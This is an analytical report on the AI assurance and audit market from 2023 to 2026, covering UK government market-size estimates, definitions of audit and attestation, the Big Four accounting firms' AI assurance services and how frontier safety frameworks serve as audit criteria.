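# The AI assurance and audit market, 2023–2026: its growth, its structure and its ties to frontier safety frameworks

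## What AI assurance is, and the two kinds of buyer

AI assurance means checking AI systems, and the organisations that build or use them, and reporting the result to someone who will rely on it, such as a customer, investor, insurer or regulator. The work ranges from testing whether a recruitment program marks down older applicants to inspecting how a company protects its most powerful model from theft. Providers include large accounting firms, small specialist companies, certification bodies and nonprofit research groups. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), estimates that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK in 2024.

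The word "assurance" comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. Measuring means gathering data on a system's performance and documents about its design and management. Evaluating means judging that material, for instance against benchmarks in a standard. Communicating means passing on the result in a report, a dashboard or a certificate. Without this last step, a team's tests give nobody else a reason to trust its product.

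The guide also says assurance requires a fixed basis for judgment: "without standards we have advice, not assurance". Auditors call the written requirements they judge against their criteria. These can come from a standard, a law or a company's own policy.

### The basic terms, applied to a hiring chatbot

Different organisations can mean different things by the same AI assurance term, according to *Public attitudes towards AI assurance*, a study by Thinks Strategy and Insight for the UK government. The most careful definitions come from the international standards for "conformity assessment", the general practice of demonstrating that a product, process, person or organisation meets specified requirements. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains these definitions.

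Suppose a supermarket chain buys a recruitment chatbot that answers applicants' questions, asks about their experience, scores their replies and sends a shortlist to a human recruiter.

An evaluation is a technical test of what the system can do or how it behaves. A tester might give the chatbot pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age, then compare the scores. The UK government's *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024) gives the example of a tool that transcribes job interviews. The supplier advertises 97% accuracy for native English speakers. On recordings that include non-native speakers, the tool reaches 95%, and the buyer goes ahead because that exceeds its own benchmark of 90%.

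An audit examines something against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The chatbot's auditor might use equality law and the supermarket's hiring policy as criteria, and would look beyond the software, for example at whether recruiters can overrule the shortlist and whether they ever do. The evidence would include evaluation results, records and interviews. In another example from the recruitment guidance, an audit of a CV-screening tool finds that it may disadvantage disabled and neurodivergent applicants. The buyer still goes ahead with the purchase, but sends applicants who declare a disability to a human reviewer, and the supplier promises a new audit every six months.

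Many "bias audits" are looser than this. The *Introduction* describes one in which an outside auditor finds that a recruitment model favours candidates from a certain area, then helps the developers fix it. An accountant would see a problem with this, because an auditor who has helped repair a system is badly placed to judge the repair.

Attestation has two meanings. In the international standards, it covers any formal statement that something meets its requirements, including a supplier's declaration about its own product. Accountants use the word more narrowly, for a formal opinion on a subject other than financial statements, given under professional standards. The accountants' meaning is more useful in this market because accounting firms sell attestation as a distinct service.

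Their standards allow three kinds of engagement, described in the Journal of Accountancy's *New possibilities when performing attestation services* (2022). In an examination, the accountant gathers enough evidence for "reasonable assurance" and gives an opinion. In a review, the accountant does less work and draws a more limited conclusion. In an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, the accountant performs steps agreed with the client and reports the findings without giving an opinion. For the chatbot, that could mean pulling 50 rejected applications and reporting that a recruiter had looked at 47 of them. A customer who sees only the accounting firm's letterhead could easily mistake this for an opinion that the hiring process is sound.

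A client's record-keeping limits which services it can buy. The *Journal* gives the example of a day care centre that wants an accountant to confirm its compliance with regulations. The centre's managers have no reasonable basis for asserting that it complies, so the accountant can offer only agreed-upon procedures. A chatbot supplier with poor records of its product's performance would be in the same position.

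Certification is a statement by an outside body that a product, organisation or person meets a standard. The supermarket might come across all three kinds, but only the product certificate would cover the chatbot itself. The other two would be a certificate for the supplier's management system and a professional credential held by the supplier's compliance officer.

Accreditation is official confirmation that a certifying or testing body is competent and impartial. The accreditor assesses that body rather than the AI system. In Britain, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) does this work. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reported that UKAS was still piloting accreditation for bodies that certify AI management systems.

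### Who does the checking

NIST sorts assessors by their relation to the product. The first party is generally the supplier or manufacturer, the second party is the purchaser or user, and a third party is independent of both.

The chatbot's supplier is the first party. It knows the most about the product and has the most to gain from a good result. The supermarket, as second party, can run the chatbot on past applications and question the supplier. The recruitment guidance suggests asking what data the model was trained on, how accurate it is across different groups of people, and what its known limits are. Wiggin's *Guidance published on responsible use of AI in HR and recruitment processes* highlights one risk from the same guidance, that a chatbot may have been trained on irrelevant or insufficient examples. But a buyer's check relies heavily on documents the supplier chooses to share.

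A third party has less stake in the result, but it needs access to the system and often doesn't get enough. According to the UK roadmap, assurance firms report that clients withhold information because of commercial confidentiality, because they put delivery first, or because they don't know what an assessor needs. An outside firm is also rarely free of commercial ties, since the company it examines commonly pays it.

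### Ordinary organisations that sell or use AI

The supermarket and its supplier belong to the larger group of buyers, which could include almost any organisation that sells or uses AI. These buyers want proof that the AI is lawful and reliable. DSIT found that specialised assurance firms sell mainly to financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, where other kinds of checks are already routine. Most customers sought assurance to protect their reputation.

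Many of these buyers are not yet sure what they need. In DSIT's survey of 1,347 business leaders, nearly all knew of risk assessments (98%) and performance testing (94%), but only 62% knew of bias audits and 35% of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI complied with existing UK rules. Unsurprisingly, consulting, training and help with procedures make up one of the two main groups of products on sale, and technical testing tools make up the other. Much of what the industry calls assurance is preparation for a check and involves no independent verification.

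When someone does check, the criteria usually come from general law, such as data protection and equality rules, or from an enterprise framework, which is a general standard or law for organisations that build or use AI. Four of these frameworks come up very often.

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary American guidance that divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST does not issue certificates for following it, but companies organise their risk management around it and assessors can use it as criteria.

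ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets the standard, but the certificate covers how the organisation works, not whether any particular chatbot is fair.

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's attestation on a service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over other areas such as confidentiality and privacy. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants did not write the SOC 2 criteria for AI, so a clean report on the chatbot's supplier would be evidence that applicants' data is safe, but not that their scores are fair.

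The EU AI Act's high-risk rules cover AI in listed sensitive uses, such as hiring. They require risk management, documentation, human oversight and a conformity assessment before a system goes on the market. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) describes that assessment as external, but the Act has providers of hiring tools carry it out themselves, so there is less compulsory work for outside assessors than the article implies.

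A legal duty to hire an outside auditor does not guarantee a useful audit either. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) says the law was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

### Frontier developers

The chatbot probably runs on a large language model that its supplier rents from another company. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable of these models. These frontier developers can buy a SOC 2 report to address their customers' ordinary concerns, as any other software firm can. They also face demand for outside checks on severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Some seek these checks voluntarily, and others because a law or a public pledge calls for them.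 The results would be of little help to the supermarket, because a model that is no use for making biological weapons can still score older applicants unfairly.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what these checks might become. It proposes that auditors, given deep access to non-public information, verify a developer's safety and security claims and assess its systems and practices. The criteria would come from the company's own safety policies, applicable regulation and industry best practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Much of this falls outside the catastrophic risks that most developers' safety policies concentrate on, so auditors would need criteria beyond the developer's own policy.

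The most distinctive document in this part of the market, for now, is the frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on severe risks. It states what the developer tests for, which results trigger safeguards and who decides. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

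The typical framework begins with a threat model, a plausible path from an AI system to catastrophe. The company uses it to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would make that path dangerously easier. One of Anthropic's thresholds, in the version METR studied, was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company then tests whether its models are approaching the threshold, and strengthens its protections if one reaches it. OpenAI's framework had two levels, "High", which required safeguards to be in place before release, and "Critical", which required them while the model was still in development.

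METR counted how many of the twelve policies contained each common part:

| Part of the framework | What it covers | Policies (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that would pose severe risk | 9 |
| Full elicitation | Testing that does not understate what a model can do | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often the company tests | 9 |
| Deployment safeguards | Limits on access and model behaviour to hinder misuse | 12 |
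| Model weight security | Protection against theft of the trained model | 11 |
| Halting deployment | Conditions for holding back a release | 9 |
| Halting development | Conditions for stopping work on a model | 8 |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight of the policy | 12 |
| Updates | How the company will revise the policy | 12 |

Three of the twelve policies had no capability thresholds, the part people most associate with these documents. All twelve covered accountability, but METR describes that element as "intentions" to set up oversight, which is weaker than a duty to admit an outside auditor.

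A more basic problem with using a framework as criteria is that the company under examination wrote it and can rewrite it. Anthropic (2026) published a third version of its policy in February 2026, and by July it had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026). The policy METR had studied was built on thresholds and the safeguards each one required, whereas the main chapters of version 3.4 cover recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, regular risk reports (with provision for external review) and governance. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

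After changes like these, an assessor who had built a service around the old thresholds would have to rebuild part of it, while the supermarket's auditor, who works from equality law and ISO/IEC 42001, would not. How much of the AI assurance market depends on frontier safety frameworks in their present form?

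## The UK government's estimates of market size

The UK government published an estimate of the size of the whole market in November 2024, and ministers, researchers and the trade press still use it two years later. It is a fair guide to the market's rough scale, but it is based on research from the winter of 2023–24 and uses a very broad definition of who belongs in the market.

The 524 suppliers in DSIT's estimate have 12,572 people working on assurance and produce £1.01 billion of gross value added (GVA). They are 84 specialised firms, 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms that sell assurance alongside other main lines of business, and 33 "in-house adopters", apparently organisations that check the AI they use. The specialised firms contribute £0.36 billion of the GVA. DSIT left out charities, universities and research institutes because they do not provide commercial services, so a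 nonprofit evaluator such as METR would not count even if it had a London office.

GVA is the value of what a firm produces minus the cost of the goods and services it bought to produce it. It is smaller than turnover, and the difference matters when one supplier hires another. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) describes how the police outsourced accuracy and bias tests of live facial recognition to the National Physical Laboratory, which subcontracted a private company. Adding up the turnover of both organisations would count the subcontracted work twice, which adding up their GVA avoids. *Where are we now with AI assurance*, from the accountants' institute ICAEW, reported the £1 billion GVA estimate as revenue.

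DSIT also estimated a gap of £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion between suppliers' current turnover and what customers might spend. These are amounts of spending, so they cannot be added to the £1.01 billion. The top of the range is nearly five times the bottom, so the estimate gives only a rough idea of how far the market could grow.

Potential customers are also not all ready to spend that money. Karner and colleagues interviewed officials and suppliers in defence, policing and national security, and found buyers who were confused about what assurance firms offer, struggled to share information with outsiders, lacked funding, and had to use slow procurement processes. One interviewee said that colleagues see assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem". Other organisations don't need to buy much. One intelligence organisation does its reviews and audits in-house and uses outside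 tools only for certain specialist tests, so an estimate that treated it as a future customer would overstate the gap.

### How the estimate came about

DSIT commissioned the estimates from the consultancy Frontier Economics. The government's procurement register lists a contract worth £159,725 that ran from 29 November 2023 to 22 March 2024 (Contracts Finder, 2023). The assessment, by Sarah Snelson and Vladislava Bar-Katz, is dated May 2024, and DSIT published it as an annex to its own report in November 2024.

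Very little of the £1.01 billion can have come from work based on frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic's first framework was about two months old when Frontier Economics started work, and the sixteen companies at the Seoul summit made their commitments two months after the contract ended.

Estimating the market's size means finding the firms, deciding how much of each firm's business is assurance, and putting a value on that part. DSIT's main report gives the national totals as single numbers, and the method is in the annex. Related studies show the usual approach. ODI's *Data assurance market* reports an earlier count by Frontier Economics, which found 890 companies in "data assurance", a related trade that checks whether data can be trusted, by matching search terms. The UK government's *Artificial intelligence sector study methodological annex* describes a fuller procedure for AI companies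 in general. The researchers shortlisted companies, took each one's headcount from its accounts or estimated it, and used surveys and web data to judge how many of the staff worked on AI. They then calculated GVA from an estimate of GVA per full-time worker.

The difficult part of the estimate is judging what share of each firm's staff works on assurance. For example, an imaginary consultancy might have 500 employees and a web page offering AI audits. If an analyst assigns 1% of its staff to assurance, the estimate is five people and, at £80,000 of GVA each, £0.4 million. Assigning 5% on the same evidence gives 25 people and £2 million. With 182 diversified firms and 225 developers in the count, such assumptions can change the total substantially.

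The £80,000 in the example is the average from DSIT's figures (£1.01 billion divided by 12,572 people). The UK government's *Artificial intelligence sector study* reported £3.7 billion of GVA and more than 50,000 people in AI-related roles, or about £74,000 per person. The two averages are close enough to suggest, but do not prove, that both studies multiplied headcount by a standard productivity figure. If they did, the £1.01 billion is the staff estimate converted into pounds, and any error in the staff estimate also affects it.

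DSIT's regional figures give some idea of the error in its estimates. It places between 47% and 69% of suppliers in London, or about 246 to 362 of the 524 firms, and between 2% and 12% in the North West, or about 10 to 63 firms. Some of that spread may come from companies with several offices. Even so, with regional ranges this wide, DSIT should have reported the workforce as a range too, perhaps 10,000 to 15,000, rather than as 12,572.

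The total also looks large beside the rest of the industry. The sector study that gave £3.7 billion of GVA had found 3,170 active AI companies. By that study's figures, assurance would employ about a quarter as many people as the entire UK AI sector and produce more than a quarter as much GVA. The AI sector grew quickly after the study, so the true proportion in 2024 was lower. The total is still surprisingly large for a market that the government calls nascent, most likely because DSIT counted a great deal of work that outsiders would not recognise as a market.

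### Who is in the market

Specialised firms and AI developers employ 96% of the assurance workforce. The 182 diversified firms and 33 in-house adopters together employ the remaining 500 or so people. DSIT doesn't divide the 96% between specialised firms and developers, but one can make a rough split by assuming that a worker in a specialised firm produces as much GVA as the average worker in the market.

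| Type of supplier | Firms | Assurance staff (approximate) | Staff per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised firms | 84 | 4,500 | 53 |
| AI developers | 225 | 7,600 | 34 |
| Diversified firms and in-house adopters | 215 | 500 | 2.3 |

The figure in the bottom row is hard to believe. Accounting firms and large consultancies that sell AI assurance belong in the diversified group by definition, and for the figure to be right, each could have only a couple of people doing this work. Defence testing shows how easily the number could change. Karner and colleagues report that QinetiQ, a defence technology company, runs testing and evaluation at 16 Ministry of Defence sites, where its work has included pairing a piloted aircraft with an autonomous one. The government says the contract behind this work secures 1,200 jobs. Most of those jobs have nothing to do with AI, but classing a tenth of them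 as AI assurance would add 120 people from one company, nearly a quarter of the bottom row's total.

DSIT describes the specialised firms in the top row as mostly microbusinesses, which have fewer than ten employees, and small or medium-sized companies. Either a few big firms raise the average to 53 staff and £4.3 million of GVA, or the £0.36 billion figure is too high.

Developers are the largest group by number of firms and, on this split, by staff. DSIT suggests that access to their own systems helps to explain this. But often nobody buys the tests that developers run on their own products or that adopters run in-house. A better starting point for measuring independent checking that customers can hire is the £0.36 billion from specialised firms, plus an allowance for diversified ones. At the market's average GVA per worker, all 500 people in the bottom row would add £0.04 billion, for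 a total of about £0.4 billion. The total would be higher if it included the assurance that some developers sell to other companies, and lower if it counted only verification, because much of what specialised firms sell is advice and software. The UK government's 2025 roadmap also describes third-party firms as a relatively small part of the market.

The 225 developers may include the UK offices of frontier developers. DSIT names none of the 225 and does not separate frontier companies from the rest, but nothing in its description excludes them. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Anthropic registered a UK business in January 2023, as Economics Observatory's *The rise of artificial intelligence* notes, ten months before Frontier Economics began its research. Perspective Economics' *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*, also commissioned by the government, counts both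 of them and OpenAI among UK AI companies, though it is broad enough to include Fujitsu and the London Stock Exchange Group, as Computer Weekly pointed out. The study doesn't show who was in the assurance count, but it would be odd for a survey of British AI developers to miss Google DeepMind. If the frontier companies are included, the £1.01 billion covers staff who test their employer's own models for dangerous abilities, work that no outside assessor could currently win.

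The roadmap's foreword repeats the figure of more than 524 companies operating in the market, but its introduction cites the November 2024 analysis for "an estimated 161 UK-based assurance firms". No group or combination of groups in the 2024 report adds up to 161. The number may refer to companies headquartered in the UK, with the other 363 being foreign companies with British operations, which would fit the many overseas names in the developer group. But DSIT describes all 84 specialised firms as UK-based, so only 77 of the remaining 440 suppliers would then be British, which seems low for a country with thousands of AI companies. The roadmap does not define the number, and it may reflect some other filter. Until the government explains it, the 161 should not be used as a count of British assurance firms, and certainly not as evidence that the market shrank from 524.

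Perspective Economics' *AI and software cyber security market analysis* (2025), a narrower government study, found 66 firms selling cyber security for AI. Its method, described as experimental, combined data collection, machine-learning analysis of company websites and a classification scheme. The 66 does not contradict the count of 524 assurance firms, because protecting an AI system from attack is a different job from assuring it, though the two overlap when a firm attacks a system to test it. But the 66 is close to the 84 specialised assurance firms. Studies find dozens of British companies that make a living from a specific AI service, and the count reaches hundreds only when studies include companies that do the work on the side or for themselves.

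### From 17 specialised firms to 84

DSIT's new analysis identified 84 specialised assurance companies, compared with 17 in the government's 2023 sector study. From this, DSIT concludes that this part of the market "has grown significantly in the space of 2 years". Such a rise would mean that the number of firms more than doubled each year.

The two numbers come from studies with different purposes. The first covered AI companies of every kind and recorded which of the 3,170 specialised in assurance. The second was a search for assurance suppliers, which will naturally find more of them, including audit or law firms that an AI industry survey might not have shortlisted because they don't build AI. The studies were also closer together in time than DSIT suggests, since Frontier Economics began work in November 2023, the same year as the study that produced the figure of 17.

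DSIT's own projection gives another reason to doubt that the number of specialised firms grew fivefold. It implies that the whole market had been growing by about 18% a year, or 40% over two years (calculated below). Specialised firms now produce more than a third of the market's GVA, so their number is unlikely to have grown fivefold in the same period unless the new firms were tiny or other suppliers shrank. If neither happened, one of the two growth rates is badly wrong, and the fivefold figure is less reliable because it comes from comparing unrelated studies.

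DSIT adds that 80% of UK-based specialised firms show "growth signals". This is better evidence because it concerns the same firms, although the main report doesn't define a signal. A more informative test would compare the rate at which assurance firms are founded with the rate for businesses generally. The ODI's study did this for data assurance and found that new firms had entered at roughly the same pace as in the economy as a whole, even though 58% of the firms were less than about ten years old.

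AI assurance may still be growing, since more organisations use AI every year and some of them pay for checks. But the increase from 17 to 84 is not a reliable measure of how fast.

### Two projections for 2035

The 2024 report projects a market of £6.53 billion by 2035, and the 2025 roadmap raises this to £18.8 billion. Both projections measure gross value added (GVA) and start from the same baseline of £1.01 billion.

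To grow from £1.01 billion in 2024 to £6.53 billion in 2035, the market would have to expand at a compound annual rate of about 18.5% [(6.53 ÷ 1.01)^(1/11) − 1]. To reach £18.8 billion by 2035, it would have to expand by about 30.5% a year [(18.8 ÷ 1.01)^(1/11) − 1]. The market would double roughly every four years at the first rate and every two years and seven months at the second.

| Year | At 18.5% a year | At 30.5% a year |
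|---|---|---|
| 2024 | £1.01bn | £1.01bn |
| 2026 | £1.4bn | £1.7bn |
| 2030 | £2.8bn | £5.0bn |
| 2035 | £6.5bn | £18.8bn |

Most of the research took place in late 2023 and early 2024, so either year could be the starting point. Starting from 2023 means counting twelve years instead of eleven, which lowers the rates to about 17% and 28%.

The projections differ because they make different assumptions about how widely British organisations will adopt AI. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* projects that the market would reach £6.53 billion if it kept growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many of today's barriers persist. The roadmap's £18.8 billion depends on the removal of "barriers to widespread AI adoption". DSIT calls assurance a derivative product, meaning that people buy it because they use AI, so much wider AI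 use would imply much more demand for assurance. The extra £12.3 billion therefore mostly reflects assumed AI adoption and provides little evidence about whether assurance firms will become better or customers more careful.

The lower figure, £6.53 billion, is Frontier Economics' estimate of the market's size if past growth continues, and policy might push it higher. People often wrongly treat the figure as conditional on intervention. The minister's foreword to the 2024 report said the market could pass £6.53 billion "if action is taken", and techUK (2024), the technology industry's trade body, told its members that the market could reach that size if market barriers are addressed. Frontier Economics considered four barriers: buyers know less than sellers, the benefits of assurance spill over to people who don't pay for it, the future of AI is uncertain, and firms fail to coordinate.

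If the UK's AI assurance market had grown at the projected 18.5% a year since 2019, it would have been worth about £430 million that year, three years before ChatGPT. That seems high for a market in which the 2023 sector study identified only 17 specialists, unless developers' internal testing made up most of it. If the 2019 market was smaller, past growth was faster and the projection is too low. If the £1.01 billion includes a lot of work that nobody sells, both the base and the projection are too high. These errors would shift the projection in opposite directions, and there is no good way to tell which is larger.

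The higher projection is harder to believe. Within eleven years, AI assurance would have to become almost five times as large as the UK's mature cyber security assurance business, which DSIT's 2024 report values at nearly £4 billion. That could happen if AI spreads through most of the economy and laws or insurers require outside checks. The government would need evidence for both, but the roadmap states the figure in one sentence of a ministerial foreword.

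Forecasts for AI as a whole offer little support because they vary so widely. To back its case for growth, the 2024 report cites a prediction that the UK AI market will exceed $1 trillion by 2035, more than five times the $184 billion it gives for the global AI industry in 2024. Karner and colleagues cite modelling that puts the global market for "AI assurance technologies" at $276 billion by 2030. These figures show that forecasters expect a large AI market, but an assurance firm can't use them to decide how many staff to hire.

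It will also be some time before anyone can tell which path the market is on. The two projections for 2026 differ by only about £0.3 billion, which is too small a difference to detect reliably with an estimate as imprecise as the first one.

No newer official measurement appears in the later literature. Karner and colleagues, writing in January 2026, relied on the £1.01 billion and £18.8 billion figures. In June 2026, Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* repeated the £18.8 billion figure but described it as the potential of "the AI market" rather than the AI assurance market. Since Frontier Economics finished its research two years ago, AI and what developers pay outsiders to test have both changed rapidly.

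### Public money, and a new prime minister

In September 2025, the government's roadmap announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways of assuring AI, with a first round of applications due in spring 2026. The fund is worth about 1% of the market's annual GVA, far too little to change its total size, but it could matter more to a handful of young companies developing new tests.

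OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) describes a broader scope for the fund than the roadmap's focus on risks from "high-capability AI systems", which seems to refer to frontier developers' work. The money can pay for research, pilot projects, prototypes and new methods for highly capable systems, with a focus on the eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy. The fund is to work alongside the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. A project might develop a way to check whether an advanced AI agent can safely handle payments at a bank. The model would be very capable, but the customer would be an ordinary organisation, and the test wouldn't depend on the developer having any particular safety framework.

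The OECD's entry listed the fund as active on 28 July 2026 but named no recipients. Without names or project descriptions, nobody outside government can tell whether the money is going to tests of frontier models or to better tools for banks and hospitals.

By that date, Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer, also of Labour, as prime minister and had reshuffled the cabinet on 20 July. The roadmap's commitments seem to have survived, although the evidence is indirect. *Government launches AI competition to help UK firms improve public services* (Woollacott, 2026) shows that Kanishka Narayan remained AI minister, and in late October he was among the ministers behind HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). In June, before Burnham took over, the government had launched the consortium that is meant to turn AI assurance into a recognised profession, and Narayan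 had called assurance "a massive part of our efforts to put AI to work". A new promise from Burnham's government to carry out the whole roadmap would be stronger evidence.

Other public programmes are larger than the £11 million assurance fund. The new government opened a £100 million competition for British AI companies in August, according to HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026). That money is for improving public services, so an assurance firm would be an unusual winner. DSIT's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme* is more promising because its focus areas include trust, integrity and assurance. It normally covers up to half of a project's eligible costs, and sometimes up to 70%. Subject to approval, DSIT intends to follow it with a programme worth up to £160 million, and even a small share of that for assurance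 could exceed £11 million.

One source of demand expected in the 2024 report has not arrived. The report cited the government's plan to impose binding requirements on the few companies developing the most powerful AI systems and to strengthen the role of what is now the AI Security Institute. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, November 2026) reported that the institute still had no legal power to make companies share their models and depended on their goodwill. The institute's own testing is government work and does not count towards the commercial market, but a legal duty to submit to outside checks could also have created paid work for private assessors. For now, a British firm that wants to test frontier models has to persuade the developers to give it access.

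## AI assurance at the Big Four accounting firms

Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, the "Big Four", are the world's largest accounting networks, and all now sell AI assurance. DSIT classes such firms as diversified, a group that its estimates give an implausible average of about two assurance staff per firm. The firms' own announcements are a better guide to which services they offer, but not to how much they sell.

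Richard Tedder, an audit partner at Deloitte, called AI assurance "critical" to the adoption of AI (Financial Times, *Big Four Firms Race to Develop Audits for AI Products*, June 2025). PwC's UK firm planned to launch its service "soon", while EY's service was "still quite a way away" (City AM, *Big Four giants eye AI assurance tools*).

### What each firm sells

PwC's US firm launched Assurance for AI on 3 June 2025. PwC aimed the service at companies that build AI or buy it from vendors and need to satisfy boards, regulators and customers (PwC, 2025). The firm offers to assess a system's robustness and fairness, as well as the client's governance, controls, data sources and the effectiveness of its monitoring. PwC compares clients' procedures with "leading practices and emerging standards and regulations" but names none of them. It also sells "independent assurance" and "other related services"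 under one label, so a buyer would have to read the contract to learn whether the work ends in a formal opinion.

On 22 July, PwC UK (2025) announced its first formal assurance over clients' AI controls, which it distinguished from the advice and model testing it had sold for years. The Financial Times had already reported that PwC was checking some clients' chatbots for wrong answers and bias. The formal assurance follows professional standards from bodies such as the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). These standards govern the accountant's work, such as how much evidence to gather, but don't define a good AI system. For that, PwC UK refers only to "relevant international frameworks and regulations".

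In February 2026, PwC Canada became the first Big Four firm in North America to launch a certification service for ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, according to BriefGlance's *PwC Canada Launches First North American ISO 42001 AI Governance Certification* (2026).

KPMG names more criteria than the others. Its US firm announced a set of services called AI Trust in May 2025, using technology from the software company ServiceNow, as Inside Public Accounting's *KPMG Launches AI Trust Services* (2025) reported. Formal assurance followed on 25 September. Bramwell (2025), in *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*, lists four products:

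- risk assessments and tests of AI models and the controls around them
- validation of a model's accuracy, assumptions and regulatory compliance
- reviews of AI-related system changes that could affect financial reporting
- attestation against defined standards or frameworks

KPMG's examples of attestation are SOC, FedRAMP (the US government's security programme for cloud services), SWIFT (the network that carries messages between banks) and HITRUST (a security framework common in healthcare). These mostly concern security and internal controls, not whether an AI system is fair.

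KPMG says in a brochure that its AI assurance aligns with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO 42001. According to TechNode Global, KPMG's Singapore practice also aligns its assurance with the EU AI Act and Singapore's governance framework, and will start with sectors such as finance, healthcare and logistics.

KPMG also buys AI assurance. Schellman, a smaller assessment firm, issued its ISO 42001 certificate. In August 2026, a KPMG AI agent that interviews staff to record their expertise was certified under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. KPMG's Aisha Tahirkheli told CFO Dive that the certification "is evidence of rigor" but does not eliminate risk, a caveat that also applies to the assurance KPMG sells.

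Deloitte sells advice and assurance together. On 12 August, it expanded its AI Controls and Assurance services, which cover governance frameworks, risk assessments, model validation, control redesign and support for clients' internal auditors (Deloitte, 2026). The firm also offers expertise in SOC reports and certifications, and says its services follow its own Trustworthy AI framework. Its customers range from companies just starting to use AI to large technology providers, which it helps to build controls into their products. As evidence of demand, Deloitte cites its own survey, in which 74% of companies planned to use AI agents within two years but only 21% had mature governance for them. Companies without mature governance may need advice well before they are ready for an audit.

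EY's offer is the hardest to define. EY (2026), an announcement of 7 April, is mostly about using AI agents in the financial audits EY conducts, but it also introduces services for "audit and non-audit clients" covering AI diagnostics, governance, risk management and controls. In it, EY acknowledges that the complexities of providing assurance on AI are "still emerging". EY's US website lists SOC reports, attestation and ISO certification among its general services. For criteria, EY's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk and Governance* names the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and two sources of technical security guidance, MITRE ATLAS and OWASP.

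None of these descriptions mentions frontier safety frameworks. The Big Four's customers are mainly companies that use AI or put it into products, and the firms use enterprise frameworks and older standards for security and controls as criteria. These services could continue unchanged without frontier developers' frameworks.

PwC, Deloitte and EY gave no revenue, staff numbers or client names for AI assurance when they announced these services, and Bramwell's account of KPMG's launch includes none either. The 130,000 assurance professionals cited in EY's announcement are its whole global assurance workforce, and presumably nearly all of them work on ordinary audits. The figure of about 470,000 people in Deloitte's announcement covers everyone in its network.

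The lack of public information about clients proves little by itself, because companies often share attestation reports only with their own customers. Still, PwC launched its service 18 months ago, and a firm with several well-known AI assurance clients would have good reason to advertise them.

### An attestation engagement from start to finish

Suppose the company that makes the supermarket's recruitment chatbot keeps losing sales because buyers want proof that it tests the chatbot for age bias. The company asks an accounting firm for a report it can show to every buyer.

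A company and its accountant first have to agree on the type of AI assurance engagement. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* describes a report on these choices from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) and its Canadian counterpart. They include whether the company is ready for an engagement, how much assurance it needs and whether the benefit justifies the cost. The accountant also has to expect enough evidence to be available, so a company with poor records may not get an opinion.

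The company then writes down its claim, which accountants call an assertion. For the chatbot, the assertion might be "From January to June 2026, we tested every new version for age bias before release, and staff reviewed every score that an applicant disputed." In a direct engagement, the company makes no such claim, and the accountant measures the subject against the criteria instead.

The accountant also needs criteria to judge the scores against. The standards call for criteria that are relevant, objective, measurable, complete and available to the report's readers. "Fair" is too vague, because two competent accountants could look at the same scores and disagree. The company might instead commit to releasing a version only if matched applications from older and younger people receive average scores within two points of each other on a 100-point scale. ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework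 would help it organise the testing, but neither contains the two-point limit. Somebody has to choose that limit, and the company would benefit from a generous one. The accountant can reject unsuitable criteria, but if the limit is lax, even a careful audit will show only whether the company met that lax limit.

The AICPA and Canadian report recommends that accountants help develop criteria for AI, according to NYSSCPA, the New York State accountants' society. Accountants' experience would be useful, but they would also influence demand for their own services.

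The accountant then tests the controls, which are the procedures meant to make the claim true. One check is whether the bias test would catch a biased version if staff ran it properly, and another is whether they ran it properly for the whole six months. SOC reports come in two types for this reason. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period.

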